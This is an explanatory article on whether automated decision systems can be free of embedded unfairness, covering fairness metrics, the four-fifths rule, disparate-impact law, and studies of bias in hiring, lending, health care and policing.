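# Can automated decision-making be free of embedded unfairness, and what can fairness testing show?

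## Automated decisions and the measures used to test them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or ranking used to make one. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, banks to assess loan applications, public agencies to assess benefit claims, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to help decide who is released before trial. Most of these systems learn from records of past outcomes for people, and critics argue that they therefore inherit any unfairness in those records. Embedded unfairness is unfairness that comes from a system's data, inputs or design, or from the quantity it predicts, whether or not anyone intended it. A fairness test is any measurement that compares how a system treats different groups of people, or similar individuals.

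### From past records to a decision

Suppose a hypothetical company wants to use an automated system to hire call-centre staff. It has files on several thousand past employees, with their application forms, supervisors' ratings and leaving dates. The files don't record who was a "good employee", so the developer has to choose something they do record for the system to predict, such as whether someone stayed for a year, their supervisor's rating, or perhaps the number of calls they handled per hour. This is called the target, or label. The choice matters a good deal to an applicant who would work fast but leave after eight months, because a target of calls per hour would favour them and a target of staying for a year would not.

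The developer next trains the system by choosing the inputs, such as schooling, previous jobs and answers to a questionnaire, and running a procedure that adjusts the weight on each input until the predictions match the recorded target as closely as possible. Although the procedure sets the weights, people choose the records, the target, the inputs and the measure of how closely the predictions match.

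A new applicant now gets a score, say 0.72, which is the model's estimate of the chance that she will stay a year. The company interviews everyone who scores 0.6 or more. That threshold is another human choice, which the data can't settle. Lowering it leads to more interviews and more early leavers, while raising it turns away more people who would have stayed. A recruiter then reviews the list and may overrule it. The applicant is either interviewed or rejected. If she gets the job, a year later her outcome is added to the records used to train the next version of the model.

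Real hiring is more complicated. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes it as a series of small decisions, from finding candidates to evaluating them, and notes that "automated" systems rarely operate without any human judgment. Developers also do not usually train a system on the same population it will be used to assess. The call-centre files cover people the company hired, while the applicants include many it would once have turned away.

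Some systems involve no training. A court might use a short scoring rule that gives defendants two points for a missed court date and one for a pending charge, and counts anyone with four or more points as high risk. An official may have set the points by judgment, or a statistician may have derived them from data and rounded them, but a defendant's lawyer can check the total. A trained statistical model may combine hundreds of inputs, with weights that no reader could follow. Hiring software includes both kinds of system. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law on job discrimination. Its guidance for employers, *Select Issues* (2023), lists examples such as résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that reject candidates who lack a set qualification, programs that rate facial expressions and speech in video interviews, and games that produce a "job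 fit" score.

Using a language model to screen job applicants changes where people make the choices that shape the result. The employer gives a general-purpose model the job advertisement, a résumé and an instruction to rate the match from one to ten, but doesn't pick a target for the model to predict or assemble files on past staff. The rating depends on the wording of the instruction and on how the developer trained the model, first to predict text across an enormous body of writing and then using judgments of its answers. The employer still decides which ratings lead to an interview.

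### Five rates from one group

Suppose a system scores 1,000 people to predict an outcome, and everyone's true outcome later becomes known. 500 people had the predicted outcome. The system flagged 500 people, 400 of them correctly. It therefore flagged 100 people wrongly, missed 100 who had the outcome, and correctly left 400 unflagged.

| Measure | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
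| Selection rate | people flagged, out of everyone | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Base rate | people for whom the outcome is true, out of everyone | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| False positive rate | people wrongly flagged, out of those for whom the outcome is false | 100 / 500 | 20% |
| False negative rate | people missed, out of those for whom the outcome is true | 100 / 500 | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | people correctly flagged, out of all those flagged | 400 / 500 | 80% |

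Most confusion about these figures comes from the denominators. A vendor who reports that one flag in five is wrong has divided the number of wrongful flags by the total number of flags. A person without the outcome who wants to know her chance of being wrongly flagged must instead divide by the number of people without the outcome. The two answers agree in this example only because the numbers are round. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect system cannot in general equalise all these measures at once.

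Which error harms the person being assessed also depends on what a flag leads to. In hiring, a flag leads to an interview, so false negatives hurt applicants, whereas in a bail hearing it may lead to jail, so false positives hurt defendants.

Testers seldom have complete data. A company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have worked, so it can calculate its selection rate exactly but can only guess its false negative rate. This is one reason tests of hiring software rely so heavily on selection rates.

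### What the law counts as discrimination

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. British and European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

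In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, to cover disparate impact. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black workers more often than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

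A disparate-impact claim under Title VII now goes through three steps. These steps appear even in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion opposing the doctrine as the EEOC has applied it. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The EEOC advised in 2023 that, in many cases, an employer is responsible for what its software does even if it bought the software from a vendor.

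It is uncertain how much of this will last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that the threat of disparate-impact suits pushes employers to decide by race, and that the law may reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational means to a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related from the start. OPM, the federal personnel office, has also removed the EEOC's selection guidelines from its hiring regulations, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar retreat in schools policy. But the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and Djuric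 (2026), in *US federal*, warns that it cannot shield employers from liability. If judges accepted it, far fewer disparities would lead to a successful claim, but the disparities themselves would be as large as before.

### Disparity, error, discrimination and unfairness

A disparity is a measured difference in results between groups. An error is a prediction that turns out to be false. Legal discrimination is disparate treatment or disparate impact. Moral unfairness is treatment that wrongs someone, whether or not it is legal. People arguing about algorithms easily confuse these four, although each can occur without the others.

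A clinic's system predicts who will break a hip and offers those people a bone scan. It flags more women than men because more women break hips. If every prediction proves right, the system produces a large disparity without any error, and it is hard to identify anyone whom the clinic has wronged or who could sue.

A benefits office's software might misread one date in every thousand, equally often for every group, with clerks correcting each mistake the same day. The office would have made errors without producing a disparity or breaking any discrimination law, and it would be hard to call it unfair.

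Discrimination in the legal sense can occur without a disparity in outcomes, as it did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Nobody of any race was promoted from that exam, and the city had made no false prediction about anyone. An official who sincerely thought the exam was a poor guide to leadership could have believed the decision was fair and still have broken the law. Software can also treat groups unequally without a disparity in overall results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours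 a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel.

A decision can also be unfair without disadvantaging one group relative to another. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges passed sentences 7% longer on average in the week after an upset defeat for the state university's football team. The effect was greater for Black defendants. Even if the effect had been the same for everyone, with no disparity, false prediction or protected characteristic involved, it would still have been unfair for a sentence to depend on a football score. A program that used an equally irrelevant input would be unfair for the same reason.

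### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an EEOC example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the White and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. When there are more than two groups, each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, gives an example with hiring rates of 60% for White applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The last three groups have impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75.

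Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the federal agencies' term for a substantially lower selection rate. Only the American Indian figure is below 0.8. The agencies adopted the rule in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies. They called it a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. Under the regulation, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact, and a ratio below 0.8 may not (EEOC, 2024).

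A practice can pass the four-fifths rule and still count as adverse impact. If a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites nationwide, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 easily passes. The ratio looks mild because it compares the shares who were not disqualified, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. According to the EEOC, the agencies would treat this as adverse impact because the difference is large enough to matter in practice and the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

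A practice can also fail the rule when the numbers are too small to be meaningful. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio is 0.75. If one of those jobs went to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would be higher, at 20% against 18.75%. Ferrara finds that any fixed cut-off has the same weakness, producing false alarms in small groups and missing real differences in large ones. The problem gets worse as testers divide people into smaller groups, such as by race, sex and age together.

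A low ratio, even one based on solid numbers, is only part of what a claimant must show in the first of the three legal steps, and the employer may still have a good justification. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and they first have to settle which population is the proper comparison, which can decide the case. Watkins, McKenna and Chen also trace how computer scientists nevertheless turned the rule into a metric named "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. The metric is only a ratio, so a developer's dashboard can report no disparate impact when a court could still find it. The metric also differs from the regulation, which compares each group with the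 one that has the highest rate. It compares a minority with the majority, so it can miss a case in which a third group does best.

A further difficulty is that software is often only one stage of a selection process. Under the EEOC regulation, the agencies normally look at the whole process and leave the individual stages alone if the overall result shows no adverse impact. A screening program with a poor ratio could therefore escape attention if recruiters' choices among the people it lets through happen to even out the totals.

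The rule may soon lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed withdrawal of the guidelines is going to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected a final decision in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The ratio will probably stay in use even if the guidelines are withdrawn, since researchers and toolkits use it and some laws require employers to have it calculated.

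### Two forms of the question

The strong sceptical claim is that no automated decision system can be free of embedded unfairness. Many researchers accept something close to the premise. Ferrara calls it widely recognised that these systems are deeply embedded with the inequalities and prejudices of their surroundings. That judgment is about the systems people have built so far, and extending it to every system anyone could build needs a further argument.

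The weaker claim is that no test can show a given system to be free of embedded unfairness. *Testing discrimination in practice* comes close to this claim. It argues that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and it warns against treating a passed test as a certificate of fairness. It still considers testing vital, because a test can prove that discrimination exists and put a lower bound on how common it is.

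The strong claim, that no fair system is possible, implies the weaker claim, that no sound test will ever certify a system as fair. The weaker claim does not imply the strong one, because a perfectly fair system might exist without anyone being able to show that it is fair. To refute the strong claim, a critic needs one fair system or a good argument that one could exist. To refute the weaker claim, a critic needs a measurement, or a set of them, whose good result would rule out every source of unfairness in the system under test.

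## How unfairness enters through records, targets and proxies

Unfairness can enter a system by at least six routes, and a measurement that rules out one may not rule out the others. The records may contain biased decisions. The target may measure the intended quantity less accurately for one group than for another. The records may include outcomes only for people selected in the past, and some groups may hardly appear in them at all. After a developer deletes a protected characteristic, other inputs may still reveal it. The records may also be accurate but describe unjust conditions. A single system can have several of these problems, and they call for different remedies.

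### Records of biased decisions

Suppose the call-centre company trains its model to predict which applicants its recruiters would have invited to interview. If the recruiters passed over women who were as well qualified as the men they invited, the model that best fits the records will also score women lower. Training cannot separate the recruiters' good judgment from their prejudice, because both appear in the records only as patterns in who got an interview, so a more accurate model reproduces both more closely.

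The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, which Dastin (2018) described in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, Amazon's engineers built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which together rated applicants from one to five stars. They trained the models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but could not guarantee that the models would not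 use other signs of sex to sort applicants. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The sources were anonymous, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin does not establish that Amazon's recruiters had discriminated, either, and a shortage of women among past applicants could have produced some of the same patterns. The tool also failed because it often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

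A model can be less biased than the people whose decisions it learns from. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) summarises a microloan study in which Hu and colleagues trained models on human evaluators' decisions. Even models without fairness correction showed somewhat less bias than the evaluators, and removing bias from the training data reduced the models' bias further.

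### A target that measures one group worse

A developer can avoid copying past decisions by predicting an outcome instead, but the outcome must be one that somebody recorded. If the recorded quantity understates the intended one for a particular group, the system will disadvantage that group, however accurately it predicts the recorded quantity.

The most thoroughly documented case is a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had data on the system's inputs, target and scores and on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital ran a programme that gave people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each year the software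 scored patients from their past insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Cost and need are closely related, since sicker people generally receive more care. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including trouble with transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to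 a Black or white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

A given score therefore meant different things for the two groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. However, Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so a test that compared scores with cost, the system's own target, would have found little wrong.

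To estimate how many Black patients the system had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, repeating the swap until patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model could reach 46.5%, because the swaps rely on illnesses from the year the system was meant to forecast.

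Three models that the researchers trained on the hospital's data give a more realistic guide. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in their target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
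| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three targets would be a defensible way to find patients likely to benefit. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, and it nearly doubled the share who were Black.

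Doctors could overrule the scores, but their review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target, an index combining health with cost, and left the patients, inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a recalculation on existing data, and in 2019 the new target was still a plan for a future version. The result therefore shows how much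 a new target can change the scores, but not whether any patient received more care because of it.

Other fields have similar targets. Policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch, and hiring software often predicts supervisors' ratings.

### Outcomes known only for the people someone selected

Sometimes the records contain no outcome for part of the population, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for court if released. Banks do not find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where officials observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases they chose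 to investigate.

Missing outcomes can make a bad model look good. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that accuracy calculations cover only people whose outcomes are known. If many jailed defendants would not have reoffended, a model that rates such people as dangerous is making serious mistakes that the accuracy calculation leaves out.

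Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that discrimination in who gets selected into the training data can make a model favour the group that was discriminated against. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 20% of Black pedestrians and 20% of white pedestrians carry contraband. In each group, half the people look nervous, and 30% of them carry contraband, compared with 10% of the calm half. Police officers notice nervousness but don't record it. They search every Black pedestrian but only those white pedestrians who look nervous. A developer could use the officers' records in three ways, with very different results.

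| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 30% | 20% |
| Contraband, treating everyone else as carrying none | 15% | 20% |
| Whether an officer would search the person | 50% | 100% |
| True share carrying contraband | 20% | 20% |

A model trained only on the searches makes white pedestrians look more likely to carry contraband. Officers searched white people only when they seemed suspicious, so those searches found contraband unusually often, while their indiscriminate searches of Black people found it at the true rate. The more prejudiced the officers are, the more lenient the model is towards the group they target, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The familiar bias against that group returns if the developer trains the model to predict the officers' decisions, or assumes that people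 who were not searched carried no contraband.

The theorem assumes that officers record what they find honestly, without planting or overlooking evidence, and that they act on information the data lack. It also assumes that the discrimination comes from a lower threshold for searching one group, rather than from, say, a stereotype. Rambachan and Roth do not call the resulting model fair. But their result means that to tell which way a model will lean, one has to know what the developer did about the missing outcomes, as well as whether there was past discrimination.

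In medicine, developers commonly count an untested patient as having a normal result, the same assumption that causes trouble in the police example. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, examined how often doctors ordered tests in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor. They matched Black and white patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. White patients were still more likely to have a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Ann Arbor, and more likely to have a metabolic panel. In Boston, 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, the test for infection in the bloodstream.

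If infections were equally common in both groups and each test were equally likely to find one, the Boston records would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients. A model trained on them could underestimate Black patients' risk, which might lead doctors to test them even less. Chang and colleagues did not show that this happens. They did not train a model, and they could not tell why doctors ordered the tests or which group received the right number. The differences were small, and for troponin, a test for heart damage, they were reversed, with Black patients tested more often by about two percentage points at each hospital.

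### Groups with few records

A model's estimates are less reliable for a group with few records. If a company has hired 2,500 people from one group and 25 from another, and about half of each group stayed for a year, the estimated share who stay is typically off by about one percentage point for the large group and ten for the small one. Training makes this worse because it usually minimises total error over all the records. A two-year gap between jobs might predict early leaving for most applicants but not for women returning from childcare. If the records include few such women, the model that fits best overall will penalise the gap for everyone.

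When face detection software struggles to find Black people's faces, its developers probably trained it mainly on white people's faces, according to Kusner and Loftus's *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020).

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those the firm's recruiters chose to interview. A standard model, trained to predict who would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, would have cut their share to 4.2%.

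The researchers also built an exploring model, which takes the uncertainty of its estimates into account. Two applicants might each have an estimated 20% chance of being a successful hire. For one, who resembles hundreds of past candidates, the plausible range is 18% to 22%. For the other, whose background is rare in the records, it is 10% to 30%. The standard model ranks them equally. The exploring model ranks applicants by the top of the range, so it ranks the unusual applicant higher, and the outcome of that interview then improves its later estimates. This model would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees to 24.3%, although the researchers gave it no diversity goal.

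Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 27% of the applicants picked by the exploring model and 32% of those picked by the standard model, compared with 10% of those picked by its recruiters. The firm never interviewed many of the people the models preferred, so the study has its own selective-labels problem. The researchers addressed this with three methods that rest on different assumptions, and the models outperformed the recruiters under all three. The study also measures success by the firm's hiring decisions, which could themselves be biased. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees, but these were consistent with the models' advantage over the recruiters.

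### Proxies

A model can still use information about a protected characteristic after it is deleted from the data, because other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a town has two postcodes of equal size. In the north, 90% of loan applicants are white and 10% are Black, and in the south the proportions are reversed. For whatever reason, 90% of white borrowers and 80% of Black borrowers have repaid their loans. The bank removes race from its records and trains a model on postcode alone. The model estimates a repayment rate of 89% for the north (nine-tenths of 90% plus one-tenth of 80%) and 81% for the south. The ten-point gap between racial groups has become an eight-point gap between postcodes, and white applicants in the south now receive the same lower estimate as Black applicants there.

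Postcode affects this model's scores only because race is related to repayment in the records. If both groups had repaid equally often, the two postcodes would have had the same score. A proxy therefore does damage in combination with some other problem, such as biased decisions or a faulty target, that makes it useful for prediction. This is how the hospital software could disadvantage Black patients without any information about their race.

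Real systems have many more inputs than one postcode, and several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Sometimes people cannot see the clue. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that medical AI systems easily learn to recognise patients' self-reported race from scans. Its experiments did not establish any new disparity in how well the systems perform, but removing the race field from a hospital form clearly would not stop such a system from recognising race.

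To detect proxies in insurance prices, Huang and Hooker fit a statistical formula to the prices without and then with the protected characteristic. If adding the characteristic changes the weight on a rating factor, that factor was partly acting as a proxy for it. In quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the shift was statistically significant for every insurer, and for 16 it was large enough to pass the researchers' threshold. The usual version of the test flagged none, because it treats the two calculations as independent even though both use the same prices. In a separate comparison, prices in minority postcodes were between $34 and $158 a year higher than in white postcodes with comparable risk. Because the data describe whole postcodes and the researchers had to infer race, they present the results as an illustration of the method, not a judgment of any insurer.

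California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report that omits people's names, descriptions of skin colour and explicit mentions of race or ethnicity. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) evaluates bc2, a tool that uses a language model to black out these details. It also removes proxies that the law leaves in, chiefly addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses and landmarks, along with hair and eye colour. The tool doesn't score anyone; a prosecutor reads the edited report and decides. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The researchers built bc2 themselves, so the evaluation isn't independent.

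The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states and used some of them to check whether the tool meets the law's requirements. In 1,067 reports, 3.3% of the edited narratives still contained at least one item that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. Most of these items were names, and an explicit mention of race or ethnicity remained in only 0.2% of narratives. When missed locations are also counted, the failure rate rises to 6.7%. An earlier version had a failure rate of 30.0%, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, so fixing the faults found during validation cut the rate by nearly 80%. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate the improvement, since they found the faults and measured the progress on the same reports.

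They then used 1,445 reports, each about a single arrestee whose race was known, to test how well a reader could still guess race. They measured the chance that a statistical model would rank a report about a non-white arrestee above one about a white arrestee from the same county. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available to the model | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
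| Everything in the original report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after the tool's further redactions | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 |

No redaction can hide the basic facts, so the researchers treat 0.529 as the floor. Redaction under the law leaves a signal of 0.173 above that floor, and the further redactions remove 0.075 of it, or 43.1% by Walia and colleagues' more exact figures. More than half of that signal survives the stricter approach. Some has to remain because a prosecutor may need a victim's exact words, even when the dialect suggests the speaker's race. The calculation assumes that every redaction succeeds and relies on a language model to judge the clues. Experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at guessing than the model.

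Removing a signal of race does not show that charging has become fairer. Walia and colleagues describe the evidence of racial bias in charging decisions as mixed, so it is unclear how much bias blinding could remove. They also suggest that a prosecutor in a county where most arrestees belong to a disadvantaged group might assume that every anonymous arrestee does, and treat everyone more harshly. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a randomised trial, *Blind Justice*, to test directly whether the software reduces bias in charging or has unintended effects. The trial has finished, but the 2026 study does not report its results.

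### Accurate records of unjust conditions

A system can pass on an earlier injustice even when its records are complete and correct. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a bank that lends to people who are likely to repay. Some employers refuse to hire disabled people, who then have less income and find it harder to repay a loan. The bank's repayment records are correct, repayment is what the bank actually wants to predict, and the forecasts may be equally accurate for disabled and non-disabled applicants. The loan decisions still add to the harm the employers did.

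Software can pick up an inequality from accurate data, as a documented case in online advertising shows. Huang and Hooker describe research by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who found that an advertising system showed a notice about careers in science and technology to fewer women than men. The system had no rule about sex, but it placed advertisements where views were cheapest, and women's views cost more because other advertisers were competing for them. The prices were real, so correcting the data would have changed nothing. People could disagree about whether the price difference is itself unjust, but it led to women hearing less about well-paid work.

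The effect of such records depends on what the decision is for. The hospital's laboratory results accurately showed that Black patients were in worse health, and using those results to allocate care would have given Black patients more help. A life insurer that used the same results to set premiums would have charged Black patients more.

### What better data can and cannot close

Under-representation is the easiest of these problems to fix with data. More records from the under-represented group reduce the sampling error and give the group more influence on the model. But a developer may have to create those records, as the exploring model does by selecting unusual applicants for interviews.

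Better data can also repair a faulty target, and the 84% reduction with the hospital software is the strongest evidence for this. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this type can be fixed without new statistical techniques. But somebody still has to decide what to measure, because health has no single precise measure, and the three targets they compared would have sent different patients to the programme.

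More data of the same kind does not help a model that imitates biased decisions, because it lets the model copy those decisions more exactly. The developer needs records of how people turned out rather than how someone judged them. Such records usually exist only for the people who got the job or the loan, so the problem of selective labels arises again.

These missing outcomes were never recorded, so to observe them a bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, or a hospital would have to test patients whom its doctors would send home. Statisticians can sometimes fill the gap by giving extra weight to selected people who resemble the unselected ones. This works if, among people whose records look alike, selection was unrelated to the outcome. Liu and colleagues show that under this assumption one can estimate exactly how far a system could improve in accuracy and fairness,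 but that without it the data generally support only a range of answers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if judges always jail a certain type of defendant, the data contain no released defendants of that type to learn from.

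Richer data can make proxies more harmful. A bank that uses street names and shopping habits as well as postcodes can infer race more accurately than it could from postcodes alone. More data helps when it lets the developer replace a proxy with a direct measure of what it stood for. For example, a car insurer can record how far people drive instead of relying on where they live.

Improving accuracy cannot close the last route, because the records are already accurate. This alone does not make unfairness inevitable, since a bank can use its forecasts differently or not at all. Kusner and Loftus propose using a causal model, which sets out explicitly which factors influence which, to estimate what a borrower's repayment would have been without discrimination. They acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data equally well. To choose between them, a developer needs experiments, expert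 knowledge and assumptions about how discrimination works, which more repayment records would not supply.

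## Whether inherited unfairness is unavoidable

With so many routes open, it is tempting to conclude that some unfairness will always get in. Set out in steps, the argument for the strong sceptical claim is:

1. Automated decision systems learn from records about people.
2. Those records bear the marks of unjust treatment or unjust conditions.
3. Learning preserves the patterns that help to predict the target, including those marks.
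4. No available correction removes all the marks.
5. So every such system is unfair to some degree.

In a typical case from Ferrara, a credit model that maximises profit may turn down creditworthy minority applicants because its data still reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods. Cases like this make the premises plausible. But the conclusion covers every system that learns, so a premise that holds only for most records or most models can't support it.

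### Records and the marks on them

The first premise leaves out systems that do not learn. A program that checks whether a claimant has reached pension age can be unfair only if the pension rule is unfair. A harder case is a scoring rule that predicts whether a defendant will miss court, using points that an official chose by judgment. The official's sense of who misses court also comes from past defendants, even if nobody recorded which ones.

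The second premise has good support in lending, hiring, policing and health care, but extending it to all records is a guess. A broken hip shows up on an X-ray whoever the patient is, so a clinic's fracture records may be close to complete for every group. Poverty may affect who falls and how strong their bones are, but its effect on the records could be too small to change any decision. The phrase "to some degree" in the conclusion covers that small effect as well as the hospital software that passed over sick Black patients. The phrase protects the argument from counterexamples, but it also makes the conclusion compatible with a system that nobody has much reason to complain about.

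### Models that are less biased than their teachers

The evidence contradicts the third premise most clearly. The microloan study mentioned earlier, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), examined an Asian lending platform whose staff approved about 44% of 311,200 applications, for loans averaging around $450. The staff favoured women in two ways. They started from a lower estimate of men's creditworthiness, which they revised as a borrower built up a history, and they had a preference for women that no repayment history changed.

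Comparing the staff with a model is normally difficult because lenders see repayment only for the people they approve, a problem known as selective labels. But for one month the platform approved everybody, so the researchers could see who repaid. Among applicants who turned out to be good borrowers, the share the staff would have approved was 9.69 percentage points higher for women than for men. A standard model trained on the repayment records of people the staff had approved reduced the gap to 7.49 points. For first-time applicants, the gap fell from 12.31 points to 6.86. The model's expected profit was also about 11% higher.

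The figures for the staff come from a statistical model of how they made decisions, not from their actual decisions that month. When the researchers removed both of the staff's biases from the training data, the model trained on that data still had a gap of 5.57 points, compared with 2.48 for simulated staff without those biases.

A model can improve on the people whose decisions shaped its training data, partly because it may not be trained to reproduce those decisions. The lending model predicted repayment, so the staff's bias affected it only through their choice of whom to approve. As Rambachan and Roth showed with police searches, this kind of selection can even make a model favour the group that suffered the discrimination. The same can happen in hiring if a manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard. The manager hires only the outstanding ones, so a model trained on how well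 employees perform will rate Black applicants more highly.

Rambachan and Roth checked their theorem on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme. They deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on the results of the searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the test confirms the theorem on realistic data but is not evidence of how biased New York's officers were.

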